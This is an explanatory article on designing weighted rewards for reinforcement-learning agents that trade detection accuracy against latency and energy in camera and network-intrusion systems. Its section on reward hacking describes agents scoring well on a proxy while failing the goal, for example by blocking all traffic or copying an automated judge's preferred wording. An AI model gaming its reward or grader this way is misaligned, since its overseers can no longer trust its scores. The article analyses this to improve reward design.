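# Weighted rewards for control agents that balance detection accuracy, latency and energy

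## What the agent controls and what its reward stands for

A detection system searches a stream of data for something its owners care about, such as pedestrians in video or attacks in network traffic. Most systems have settings that trade detection quality against time, electricity and computing capacity. In some systems, a separate program adjusts these settings while the detector runs. Engineers increasingly produce that program with reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score, called the reward. The resulting control agent decides how the detector runs and, in some systems, what happens after an alarm. Designers usually build its reward from a term for detection minus penalties for delay, energy use and other drawbacks.

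A traffic camera might have a light object detector that runs quickly but misses many objects, and a heavy one that finds more but takes longer and draws more power. The agent picks one of them for each frame.

Some agents defend a network gateway, the device that connects a building's sensors and appliances to the internet. When an attacker floods the gateway with traffic from many machines at once, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the agent picks a response. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues built two such agents, DeepEdgeIDS and AutoDRL-IDS (*Green Deep Reinforcement Learning for IoT Edge Intrusion Detection*, 2025). Each can limit the packet rate, restrict SYN requests (the messages that open a connection), drop suspicious packets or blacklist the addresses that send them.

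### One control step

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Video Object Recognition in Mobile Edge Networks*, built a version of the camera case whose light option is a tracker. The tracker takes the boxes that the last full detection drew around vehicles and shifts them to follow the motion. The heavy option sends the frame to a nearby server with a large detector. Each frame is one control step. The agent observes how far the picture has moved since the last full detection, how many frames ago that was, how many frames are waiting, and how fast the wireless link is, then chooses to track or send. Its choice produces a set of boxes after some delay and may lengthen the queue. The agent then receives a reward, a number that rises with the accuracy of the boxes and falls with the delay.

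The gateway goes through the same loop. DeepEdgeIDS observes the packet rate, counts of two kinds of connection message, and an anomaly score from an autoencoder, a neural network that is trained to reproduce normal traffic and reproduces unusual traffic badly. The system only monitors traffic when the score is below a threshold, so an attack that the autoencoder reproduces well never reaches the agent.

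The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a reward fourteen frames ahead counts for a little under half of an immediate one.

Later rewards matter because one action can delay many later frames. On the hardware that Guo and colleagues used, tracking took about 0.47 seconds per frame, while uploading and fully detecting one took about 1.45 seconds. If frames arrive every 0.5 seconds and the agent sends one to the server, the next frame waits 0.95 seconds. Even if the agent only tracks after that, the wait shrinks by just 0.03 seconds per frame, so one full detection delays roughly thirty later frames and adds about 15 seconds of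 waiting in total. With frames 0.7 seconds apart, the same detection delays four frames and adds less than two seconds. In the experiments, when frames came every 0.5 seconds and waiting carried a heavy penalty, the agent never chose the server again after the compulsory first detection.

The agent's actions also change what it observes next. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) describes this for networks whose switches take instructions from a central controller. Even correct blocking can generate so many requests and rule changes that the controller falls behind, and the overload biases the observations the agent uses for its next decisions.

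### Measures of detection and cost

The verdicts of a yes-or-no detector fall into four groups: real events it flags, real events it misses, harmless cases it flags, and harmless cases it passes. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of real events that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real events. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

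The four measures can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 connections are attacks, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 198 harmless connections. Its recall is 90%, its false-positive rate 2%, its precision 31% and its accuracy 97.9%. A detector that flags nothing would be 99% accurate. For this reason, Google advises developers against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

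In video, a verdict must also include a position, so a box counts as correct only if its label is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Papers on cameras often use "accuracy" to mean something other than the share of correct verdicts. Guo and colleagues use it for the average overlap between the system's boxes and the true ones. *ASTRA* (Ghasemi, Kostic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that adjusts the resolution and frame rate of street cameras, uses it for the F1 score, a single number that combines precision and recall.

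Latency is the time from input to decision. Ghasemi and colleagues include the time spent encoding, sending and decoding the video and running the detector; Guo and colleagues add the time a frame spends in a queue. Latency depends on both the model and what else the device is doing. *RAMS* (Khemani, Leri and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that switches between three sizes of detector on one device. It reports that the heaviest detector took 448 milliseconds on an idle laptop processor and could take over 1,500 under load.

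Energy is power multiplied by time, so a device that draws 10 watts for half a second uses 5 joules. Emissions are energy multiplied by carbon intensity, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) expresses in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A gateway that draws 5 watts all day uses 0.12 kilowatt-hours, which produces 48 grams of carbon dioxide at an intensity of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

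### Why fixed settings waste resources

A fixed setting that can handle the hardest moments uses more computation than the easy ones need. *ECORE* (Alqahtani, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared a light and a heavier detector on 5,000 photographs. On pictures with a single object, the two were about equally accurate, and the light one used about half the energy. On pictures with four or more objects, the heavier one scored nearly twice as high. A program that estimated the number of objects and routed each picture accordingly cut energy by 35% and latency by 49%, with a 2% loss of accuracy, compared with methods that put accuracy first. A program can also skip the detector on some frames. *Albireo* (2026) treats that choice as the natural way to control energy use, because running the detector accounts for most of the work on the graphics processor.

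None of this requires reinforcement learning. Alqahtani and colleagues use a simple rule that keeps the options whose accuracy is close to the best available, then picks the one that uses the least energy. But hand-written rules rely on assumptions about the setting they were written for. *RedunCut* (2025) reports that existing rules for choosing a model beat a fixed choice on surveillance video, but use more compute than a fixed choice on video from moving vehicles at low and medium accuracy targets.

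Designers who use reinforcement learning usually give another reason for it. In *SmartDet*, Callegaro, Restuccia and Levorato (2022) argue that conditions change too fast for a static optimum and that current actions affect the system's later states. The second point distinguishes their problem from that of Alqahtani and colleagues, whose proof that the simple rule is optimal assumes that each picture is a separate decision. If sending one frame delays thirty others, choosing the best option for each frame separately can give a poor overall result.

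The evidence that a learned controller is worth using is weaker than the argument for one. Callegaro and colleagues compared theirs with two fixed policies. It raised average recall by 4% over the policy that used the most resources, while sending half as many frames for detection, and by 20% over the policy that used the fewest. Because both fixed policies were extremes, these results show the value of adapting but not whether a learned controller would beat a well-tuned rule.

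### Goal, reward and measurement

Any method for choosing the settings needs a definition of a good choice. Three things are easy to confuse in that definition. The intended goal is what the designers want, which for the gateway is that attacks fail, legitimate users stay connected and the device does not waste power. The proxy reward is the number the agent trains on. The measurements are the readings used to compute that number, such as packet counts, anomaly scores and processor power. The proxy can omit part of the goal, for example if no term covers the users whom the gateway cuts off by mistake. The measurements can also be inaccurate.

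*An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that defends a model of a hospital network, and whose reward can be far from its goal. The agent earns +1 when two servers have recorded no failed remote logins in the last five seconds, and −1 when they count as under attack. The reward is meant to represent a network free of intruders, but it is based on a count of failed logins. That count would also be zero after an attacker had guessed the password and got in, or if the agent had cut off every login, including those of hospital staff.

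Camera systems cannot directly measure what is actually in the picture. Guo and colleagues could compute rewards from video with hand-labelled boxes because their agent finished learning before deployment. A system that keeps learning or searching in live use has no such labels. Ghasemi and colleagues instead run the detector occasionally at its highest resolution and frame rate, and treat its output as the truth. The score therefore treats any object the detector misses at that setting as absent.

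*ASTRA* also tested a substitute for the high-resolution reference that needs fewer resources, the detector's confidence in its own answers. The search procedure and the accuracy target of at least 0.85 stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the measurement unusually well. With the high-resolution reference, the system met the target more than 90% of the time. With confidence scores, it missed the target about 75% of the time with two cameras, 85% with four and 90% with eight. *ASTRA* involves no reinforcement learning, but an agent trained on the same confidence scores would receive the same misleading signal.

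A measurement can also depend on the choices it is used to evaluate. *RAMS* includes a safety rule that keeps a stronger detector running for half a second after the system detects a pedestrian or cyclist. Khemani and colleagues found that the lightest detector recognises only 24.2% of these road users, so the rule cannot respond to the rest while that detector is running. Their evaluation score had a related weakness, because it gave extra weight to frames in which the detector had reported a pedestrian or cyclist. By that score, the safety rules improved on plain switching by 47.3% under heavy load. When the researchers used the true labels to choose which frames got extra weight, the improvement fell to 25.4%.

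### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is behaviour that gains proxy reward but serves the intended goal worse. For example, a gateway rewarded only for reducing traffic could score highly by blocking everyone. The idea is close to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people or programs work to raise the measure itself. Theorists have also defined reward hacking formally, by comparing how two rewards rank the same policies.

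*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from language models. An automated judge graded a system's explanations of defects. A change to the system's instructions made the explanations copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The case is mild because task performance did not fall, but the higher score was not evidence of improvement.

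An agent can learn to exploit an error in its score without any intention to cheat, because a procedure that keeps whatever scores well will keep behaviour that exploits the error along with behaviour that does the job. Errors do damage when they rank a worse behaviour above a better one. Wahi points out that a proxy that overstates the true value of every output by the same amount still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing by it does no harm.

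It can be hard to tell from the reward alone whether an agent has hacked it. The camera agent that stopped using the server was trading accuracy for speed under a formula that heavily penalized waiting. This is what the owners wanted if they need fast answers and can tolerate drifting boxes, but it is a failure if they need to count vehicles correctly.

### What a convergence proof covers

Jamshidi and colleagues support their gateway agents with a proof that training converges. The proof concerns Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return to expect from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. In a correct table of Q-values, every entry equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best entry for the state that follows, averaged over what may follow. The Bellman operator, T, takes any table of guesses and replaces each entry with that expression.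 For any two tables Q₁ and Q₂,

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

where the bars stand for the largest difference between matching entries. Each application shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. At γ = 0.95, less than 1% of the original error remains after a hundred applications, and repeated application leads to a single correct table, Q*. Training works from samples instead of exact averages, so the full argument adds conditions on how quickly the learning steps shrink, and it requires rewards that stay within fixed limits.

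That last requirement is the only condition the proof places on the reward. The immediate rewards cancel in the difference TQ₁ − TQ₂, so the inequality holds whatever their values. If the detection term had the wrong sign, the same proof would guarantee convergence to the policy that is best at missing attacks. Convergence means that the agent finds the optimum of the reward as written. Whether that optimum is good depends on the terms, the weights and the measurements.

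The classical result also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and that training revisits every entry infinitely often. Both gateway agents use neural networks instead, and the inequality alone does not guarantee that these networks converge.

Jamshidi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that convergence ensures a policy with high accuracy and minimal false positives and energy use. Their inequality cannot support this conclusion, because the best policy for a weighted sum may produce more false positives if doing so lowers energy use. Their evidence on detection comes from a separate evaluation against labelled traffic, in which DeepEdgeIDS reached a recall of 97.6% and a precision of 92.4%.

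## How accuracy, delay and resource use are combined into one number

Training maximises a single number, so a designer who cares about several things must first merge them. Most designers add the terms, though some multiply them, as the model-search system MnasNet does with accuracy and latency. The usual sum has the form

reward = (weight × detection) − (weight × delay) − (weight × energy) − …

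The agent receives only the combined reward. Suppose this is accuracy minus 0.1 for each second of delay. An accuracy of 0.7 after one second and an accuracy of 0.9 after three seconds both give a reward of 0.6, so training favours neither. Training reinforces behaviour that raises the total, even if one of the terms gets worse.

### Weighted sums in raw units

The camera agent of Guo and colleagues has one of the simplest rewards. After each frame it receives

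R = A − αH − βW,

where A is the overlap between its boxes and the true ones, H is the time spent handling the frame, and W is the time the frame waited in the queue. The weights α and β convert seconds into accuracy. On the hardware in that study, the server took about 0.98 seconds longer per frame than the tracker. With α = 0.1, the server must therefore raise the overlap by about 0.1 to be worth using, even before the agent pays for the frames that queue up behind it. With α = 0.5 it must raise the overlap by about half, which is rarely possible. Guo and colleagues let each device have its own weights, because a device that classifies objects in detail can tolerate delay and one that avoids obstacles cannot.

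The same weights can favour different settings when the scene changes. In *Edge-assisted Video Object Detection with Adaptive Resource Allocation and Model Selection*, Chi, Zhang and colleagues scored the settings of one detector by a weighted sum of accuracy and latency. The best setting was 896 pixels at 20 frames per second for a video of slow pedestrians, and 768 pixels at 30 frames per second for fast vehicles. Resolution mattered more for the pedestrians because they were smaller, and frame rate mattered less because they moved less between frames. Their system, Adaptive-EVOD, trains an agent to make such choices frame by frame. Compared with earlier methods, it cut latency by 5.7% to 18.3% and raised accuracy by 7.8% to 23.4%.

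The scale of the detection term matters as much as the weights. *Task-Oriented Computation Offloading for Edge Inference* (2025) replaces accuracy, which is unknown in live use, with the sum of the detector's confidence scores for all the boxes it draws. A crowded street with twenty boxes at 0.6 confidence scores 12, while a street with one such box scores 0.6. With fixed weights, a second of delay therefore counts for far less relative to the detection term on the crowded street.

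### The gateway agents

The reward for the two gateway agents has six terms. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon-Aware Intrusion Detection*, write it as

R = αDR − βFPR − λL − δE − εM − ζC.

DR is the detection rate (also called recall), FPR is the false-positive rate, L is the system's response time, E is the energy used in the step, M is the share of the gateway's memory in use, and C is emissions. The six Greek letters in front of these terms are their weights.

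C is E multiplied by the carbon intensity κ, so the third and last penalties both apply to the same energy use. Their combined penalty is δ + ζκ per unit of energy, and if κ is constant they act as a single term.

DeepEdgeIDS and AutoDRL-IDS optimise the same sum but learn differently. DeepEdgeIDS relies on its autoencoder and needs no labelled attacks, which raises the question of how its detection rate can be measured during training. AutoDRL-IDS learns from labelled traffic, which it processes as a sequence with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It moves its Q-values toward supervised targets Q* by minimising the squared error (Q − Q*)².

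The paper gives no values for the weights, which would matter a great deal because the terms differ so much in size. In a log from the test gateway, energy readings rise from 0.96 joules in normal operation to 110 joules when an attack begins and 138 joules when it becomes severe. Over the same period, memory use rises from 24% to 65% and response time from 0.35 to 0.65 seconds. If these readings entered the reward directly and every weight were 1, energy use during the severe attack would subtract 138 points from the reward, while perfect detection would add only 1. The energy weight, δ, would have to be less than about 0.007 to keep the energy penalty below the largest possible detection reward. The penalty for energy used in normal operation would then be close to zero.

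Jamshidi and colleagues tested the agents on Raspberry Pi 4 computers, which are small and cheap enough to serve as gateways. DeepEdgeIDS was 98% accurate and AutoDRL-IDS 94%, compared with 97% and 93% in live operation under attack. DeepEdgeIDS used about 35% of the processor, against 25% for AutoDRL-IDS. It also used more energy, a difference the paper describes as statistically significant but small in practice. Four of the six existing methods in the paper's comparison were more accurate than either agent. The paper does not report how much energy those methods used, so it is unclear whether the agents' lower accuracy came with lower energy use.

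The results also cannot show what the cost terms achieved, because the paper reports no run without them. The sensitivity test changes only the exploration setting, which controls how readily the agent tries new actions, although the paper presents the test partly as a test of the carbon-aware reward. The two agents share the same reward but differ in their networks and training, so comparing them reveals little about the reward.

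All four of the agent's actions restrict traffic, and none makes the detector smaller or switches it off. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the higher consumption of DeepEdgeIDS to its continual learning, which these actions do not control. Penalizing consumption that stays the same whatever the agent does lowers every reward equally, so it does not change which action is best. The energy terms can therefore influence this agent only through the work that each action saves or creates.

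### A weight is a price

A weight determines how much detection accuracy an agent will give up to save one unit of delay or energy. In *Infer-EDGE*, Mounesan, Zhang and Debroy (2025) ran six image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, on a Jetson TX2, a small computer that a drone could carry. Their measurements can be used to work out what trade-offs different weights would produce.

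| Model | Accuracy | Latency (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 69.76% | 0.63 | 3.73 |
| VGG11 | 69.04% | 1.04 | 6.17 |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 0.98 | 7.46 |
| VGG19 | 72.40% | 1.86 | 11.83 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.43% | 4.29 | 28.00 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.11% | 7.85 | 50.99 |

Suppose an agent can pick any of the six models for each picture, and its reward is the model's accuracy in percentage points minus w times the energy used in joules. VGG11 can never give the highest reward, because ResNet18 is more accurate and uses less energy. The same is true of VGG19 and DenseNet121 compared with ResNet50.

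Among the remaining models, the choice depends on w. ResNet50 is 6.39 points more accurate than ResNet18 and uses 3.73 joules more, so it is worth the extra energy if w is below 6.39 ÷ 3.73, or about 1.71. DenseNet161 is 0.96 points more accurate than ResNet50 and uses 43.53 joules more, so it is worth running only if w is below 0.96 ÷ 43.53, or about 0.022.

ResNet50 therefore scores highest at every energy weight w between about 0.022 and 1.71. A designer could start near the bottom of that range and make w seventy times larger without changing the agent's behaviour. At either end, however, a small change has a large effect. Lowering w from 0.023 to 0.021 multiplies energy use by almost seven and raises accuracy by less than one point. Raising it from 1.70 to 1.72 halves energy use and lowers accuracy by more than six points.

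These figures are averages over many pictures. When an agent responds to each scene, the accuracy gain, delay and resource use vary between scenes. The break-even weight therefore varies too, and the agent's average behaviour may change more smoothly. The jumps are sharpest when there are few options and their delay and resource use are stable.

Penalties for related measures also add up. DenseNet161 is 6.86 seconds slower than ResNet50 and uses more energy. An energy penalty of 0.015 points per joule reduces its advantage by 0.65 points, and a latency penalty of 0.1 points per second reduces it by 0.69 points. Neither penalty alone changes the choice, but together they take off 1.34 points, and DenseNet161 is no longer the best option. A designer who tested each weight separately would miss this. The gateway reward has four penalty terms, and energy, memory use and response time all rise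 together in the log during an attack.

### Normalised terms

Many designers rescale the terms before adding them, so that joules and seconds do not enter as raw numbers. Infer-EDGE itself works this way. Its agent manages a group of drones that share a server. For each drone it chooses between a light and a heavy version of a classifier and picks a cut point, the layer after which the server takes over the computation. The reward, averaged over the drones, is

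R = w₁S_acc + w₂S_lat + w₃S_en, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

The accuracy score is an S-shaped function of the version's accuracy a:

S_acc = 1 / (1 + e^(−p(a − q))).

Here q is the accuracy at which the score reaches one half, and p sets how steeply the score rises there. Accuracy differences near q therefore change the score more than differences far above or below it. If q is 72% and p is 0.5 per percentage point, ResNet18 scores 0.25, ResNet50 0.89 and DenseNet161 0.93. The paper does not give its values of p and q.

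The other two scores measure savings:

S_lat = 1 − T / T_local and S_en = 1 − E / E_local.

T and E are the latency and the drone's energy use with the chosen cut, and T_local and E_local are the values if the same version ran entirely on the drone. A score of 0 means no saving, and a score of 0.9 means a 90% saving.

As a side effect, this scaling penalizes each joule half as much for the heavier version, ResNet50, as for ResNet18, because each version has its own reference value. ResNet18 uses 3.73 joules when it runs locally and ResNet50 uses 7.46, so each joule lowers the reward by w₃/3.73 for ResNet18 and w₃/7.46 for ResNet50. If offloading work to the server saves 90% of the energy in both cases, ResNet50 still uses twice as much as ResNet18, but the energy score is the same for both.

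Tests of the weights fit this explanation. Mounesan, Zhang and Debroy (2024) varied them in *EdgeRL*, an earlier paper that uses the same reward. Accuracy stayed high even when its weight was zero. When energy carried all the weight, the paper still lists the heavy version as the choice in each of the three model families, although it also reports some loss of accuracy for ResNet. Mounesan and colleagues conclude that the heavy versions are more efficient once split. But the heavy versions look efficient mainly because the reward compares each one with itself. In the *Infer-EDGE* measurements, VGG19 at its best cut point for energy used almost twice as much energy as VGG11 did at its own.

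The energy weight changed where the agent split VGG19, which was after layer 5 when only energy counted and after layer 10 when only latency counted. Greater emphasis on energy kept a drone running VGG in the air only about six seconds longer, because flying uses far more power than computing and the energy score doesn't include flight.

Mounesan and colleagues do not report the weights behind their main results, which makes those results hard to interpret. On a slow mobile connection, the agent trained on all three terms reduced latency by 47%. An agent trained only on latency reduced it by 62%, and one trained only on energy reduced it by 47%. The combined reward therefore worked much like an energy reward on that connection. On Wi-Fi, the three agents were within three percentage points of one another.

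SmartDet takes another route to comparable terms. Callegaro and colleagues built it around a phone-sized device that tracks objects on every frame and sends some frames to a server for full detection. When a result comes back late, the device can run the tracker again from the frame that it describes, a procedure they call Katch-Up. This improves the boxes but raises the device's power draw from about 3.5 to 3.9 watts. The reward is

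R = 0.1R₁ + 0.2R₂ + 0.7R₃,

where R₁ is recall, R₂ is based on the share of frames that use Katch-Up, and R₃ is the number of frames until the next full detection, so a larger R₃ means less use of the network and server. The paper defines R₂ as the amount of Katch-Up used. With a positive weight, that would reward the extra work, so the trained version presumably reverses the sign.

Callegaro and colleagues standardise the terms, which usually means dividing each by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Recall has the smallest weight, but it doesn't necessarily matter least, because its effect on the reward also depends on its standard deviation. With a weight of 0.1, raising recall from 0 to 1 changes the reward by 5 points if the standard deviation is 0.02, but by only half a point if it is 0.2. The paper does not give the standard deviations, so readers can't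 calculate how much a given change in each original measurement affects the reward.

The reward also deliberately omits the latency of full detection. The tracker supplies boxes for every frame while the server runs detection, so the user never waits. A slow server harms the result only by making the tracker's starting point out of date, and the recall term already reflects that.

### Deadlines

A fixed penalty for each millisecond of delay suits some tasks poorly. If a car's camera produces 30 frames per second, each result must be ready within about 33 milliseconds, but having it in 20 may bring no further benefit. For such tasks, a designer can give the reward only if the result arrives on time, and zero otherwise.

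Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AyE-Edge*, use a softer version for a phone. Their system chooses which frames to process, how fast the processors run, and how much of the detector to prune away. With A for accuracy, P for average power, T for predicted latency and D for the deadline of 33 milliseconds, the reward is

R = A − αP if T ≤ D,

R = A − αP − (T − D)/D if T > D.

Finishing earlier than the deadline does not increase the reward, but each millisecond past it lowers the reward by about 0.03. For strict deadlines, users can replace this growing penalty with a constant one. The constant penalty is large for any missed deadline, but it is the same at 34 milliseconds as at 340, so an agent that will miss the deadline anyway gets no more reward for reducing its delay.

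The agent can exceed a soft deadline, but it incurs a penalty. With SSD, the slower of the two detectors in the study, the system averaged 34.8 milliseconds per frame, slightly over the limit, and the penalty at that latency is about 0.05. When the researchers restricted the phone to low processor speeds, the average rose to 45.1 milliseconds, where the penalty is about 0.37.

The scale of A determines how much accuracy is needed to offset such a penalty. Wu and colleagues measure accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision and recall over all types of object. They report mAP from 0 to 100 and power in watts, and set α to 1 by default, but they do not state which mAP scale the reward uses. If A runs from 0 to 1, one extra watt lowers the reward as much as a drop in accuracy from the maximum to zero. If it runs from 0 to 100, an extra watt is equivalent to losing a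 single point of mAP, and the deadline penalties are negligible.

The same results can rank in opposite orders under the two readings. With the faster detector, YOLOv5, the system reached an mAP of 70.3 at 0.10 watts in normal use and 64.0 at 0.01 watts at low processor speeds. Before any penalty for lateness, the low-speed result is better by 0.027 on the 0-to-1 scale but worse by 6.2 on the 0-to-100 scale. The system's main result holds under either reading. Processing every frame at full speed gave an mAP of 70.2 and used 3.04 watts, so AyE-Edge matched that accuracy with 97% less power.

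### Step penalties

A designer can also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a measurement is past a set threshold. For example, a drone's agent might lose one point at every step on which the battery is below 20%. The penalty is the same at 19% as at 2%, so it adds urgency only at the threshold. The agent will save power earlier only if it learns that its current choices bring the penalty closer. Infer-EDGE has no such penalty, although its agent observes the battery level.

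A wrong answer can trigger a step penalty too. Khandel, Rassafi and colleagues (2019), in *SensorDrop*, trained an agent to decide which of six cameras should send their images to a cloud server. The server then labels the scene as a car, a bus, a person or none of these. If d cameras send images, the reward is

R = 200 − 100(d/6)² if the label is right,

R = −ζ if the label is wrong.

A plain weighted sum rewards an agent for saving data even when it fails at the task. The reward used here gives credit for saving data only when the label is correct. The penalty for a wrong label is the same no matter how many cameras took part.

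The saving can still outweigh accuracy. A correct label earns 197 with one camera and 100 with all six. The paper does not give ζ for this reward, but if it is 100, the agent would prefer a single camera that is right 68% of the time to six cameras that are always right. In Khandel and colleagues' experiment, sending everything gave 98.6% accuracy and an average rescaled reward of 0.51. The trained agent sent about a quarter as much data and was right 85.0% of the time, but its reward was higher, at 0.84. Whether that result is better in practice depends on how much a wrong label harms the people who use the cameras.

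A second version of the reward makes the trade-off easier to adjust. A correct label earns K + (1 − K)/d, where K lies between 0 and 1, and a wrong one subtracts 0.75. When K is close to 1, using extra cameras reduces the reward for a correct label only slightly. At K = 0.4, the agent was right 88.0% of the time and sent 35.2% of the data. At K = 0.9, its accuracy rose to 91%.

The weights do not explain why accuracy stopped at 91%. At K = 0.9, an agent with that accuracy can earn at most 0.84 per decision, even if it never uses more than one camera. The simplest alternative, sending all six images every time, is right 98.6% of the time and would earn about 0.89. The trained agent had therefore settled on a policy that earned less of its own reward. The small data set, with 680 training examples, may be part of the reason. A designer who did not compare these rewards could easily blame the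 weights and start adjusting them.

The table lists the main rewards by their terms, weights and scaling.

| System | Detection term | Cost terms | Weights | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker-or-server camera | Box overlap | Handling and waiting time | Set for each device | None; delays in seconds |
| DeepEdgeIDS and AutoDRL-IDS | Detection rate, false-positive rate | Response time, energy, memory, emissions | Not reported | Memory as a share of the total; none given for the other costs |
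| Infer-EDGE | Classifier accuracy | Latency, energy | Sum to 1; main values not reported | S-curve for accuracy; costs relative to the same version run locally |
| SmartDet | Recall | Katch-Up use, frequency of full detection | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | Standardised |
| AyE-Edge | mAP | Power, lateness | 1 for power by default | Lateness as a share of the deadline; scale of mAP not stated |
| SensorDrop, first version | Right or wrong label | Number of cameras | 200 and 100; error penalty not reported | Squared share of cameras |

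## How the weights are chosen and why the choice is hard

Designers often start from a statement of importance, such as "accuracy matters twice as much as energy". This does not determine the reward, because each weight multiplies a number whose size depends on the measure's unit and on how far the measure can vary.

### Units and ranges

The image classifiers that Mounesan and colleagues measured include ResNet18 (69.76% accurate, 3.73 joules per picture), ResNet50 (76.15%, 7.46 joules) and DenseNet161 (77.11%, 50.99 joules). One possible reward for choosing among these three is twice the accuracy minus the energy.

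| Units | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 0 to 1, energy in joules | **−2.33** | −5.94 | −49.45 |
| Accuracy from 0 to 100, energy in joules | 135.79 | **144.84** | 103.23 |
| Accuracy from 0 to 100, energy in kilojoules | 139.52 | 152.29 | **154.17** |

The weights are 2 and 1 in every row, yet each model comes out best once.

Rescaling each measure so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1 removes the units, but the effect of each weight then depends on which options are available. With three models available and weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for energy, ResNet50 scores 0.87 for accuracy and 0.92 for energy, so its reward is 2.66. DenseNet161 gets 2 and ResNet18 gets 1. If ResNet18, the lowest-ranked model, is removed, ResNet50 becomes the least accurate option and scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for energy, a total of 1. DenseNet161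 still gets 2 and is now the best choice, although neither model has changed. The range of the accuracy scale has shrunk from 7.35 percentage points to 0.96, so the same weight makes each percentage point count for far more.

Decision analysts, who study choices between options that differ in several respects, handle this with a method called swing weighting. The designer imagines an option with the worst available value on every measure, here 69.76% accuracy and 50.99 joules, then decides whether raising accuracy to 77.11% or cutting energy to 3.73 joules would be the more valuable improvement, or swing. The designer rates the more valuable swing 100 and the other relative to it. If accuracy gets 100 and energy 50, the gain of 7.35 percentage points in accuracy is worth twice as much as the saving of 47.26 joules, so saving one joule is worth 0.078 percentage points of accuracy.

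Removing ResNet18 from the list shrinks the swings to 0.96 percentage points of accuracy and 43.53 joules of energy. A designer who values each percentage point and each joule as before must now rate the accuracy swing at about 13 and the energy swing at about 46. The energy rating is now three and a half times the accuracy rating, although the designer's preferences haven't changed and ResNet50 remains the best choice.

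Swing weighting, like every weighted sum of raw measures, assumes that a percentage point is worth the same anywhere in the range. It also requires the designer to know the range of each measure. For a control agent, the designer can get a first estimate by running the lightest setting on every frame, then doing the same with the heaviest.

A common unit would make separate weights unnecessary. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes converting all outcomes to money for self-driving cars, where the penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and prison. The paper notes that some conversions already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million.

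Converting the reward terms to money would nearly eliminate the energy term for a gateway on mains power. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 5-watt gateway costs less than four cents a day to run. A drone's electricity is just as cheap, but the energy it uses for computing shortens its flight, so that energy should be priced at the value of the lost flying time.

### Trial and error

Most designers adjust the weights by hand. They write a weighted sum, train an agent, watch what it does, change the weights and train again. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their published driving rewards, and all eight teams that answered described some version of this process. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*).

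Some of this adjustment is legitimate. Designers can learn from an agent's behaviour that they misunderstood what they wanted, and Knox and colleagues accept changes to the reward for that reason. They object to changing the definition of the task so that one learning algorithm does better on it. The resulting weights may suit that algorithm, with its particular settings and length of training, and work badly when these change.

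Booth and colleagues tested how serious this problem is in a small simulation, where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The intended goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

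The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by how well the agents met the intended goal, and did the same under different training settings. The rankings barely agreed, so a reward that was good under one setting was not reliably good under another. When the discount factor γ or the learning rate changed, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Under one of the rewards, agents spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. In a smaller set of 107 rewards, the best reward differed for five of the six pairs of algorithms.

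Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same world. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. Counting all of these cases as overfitting uses a broad definition, since it ignores which algorithm the participant had chosen. For 53% of all participants, even the best possible policy under their reward failed at the task in some layouts, a result that does not depend on any learning algorithm. The share of valid rewards was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners.

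Many participants made the mistake of ranking the four situations from worst to best and giving each a number without adding up what the agent would collect over time. One of them chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes for food risks becoming thirsty far from the water and losing a point on each step back when it is also hungry.

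The designer of a gateway reward can make this mistake too. A bonus for saving energy can seem too small to matter compared with the bonus for stopping an attack, but the agent can collect it at every step when there is no attack, so the total can grow large.

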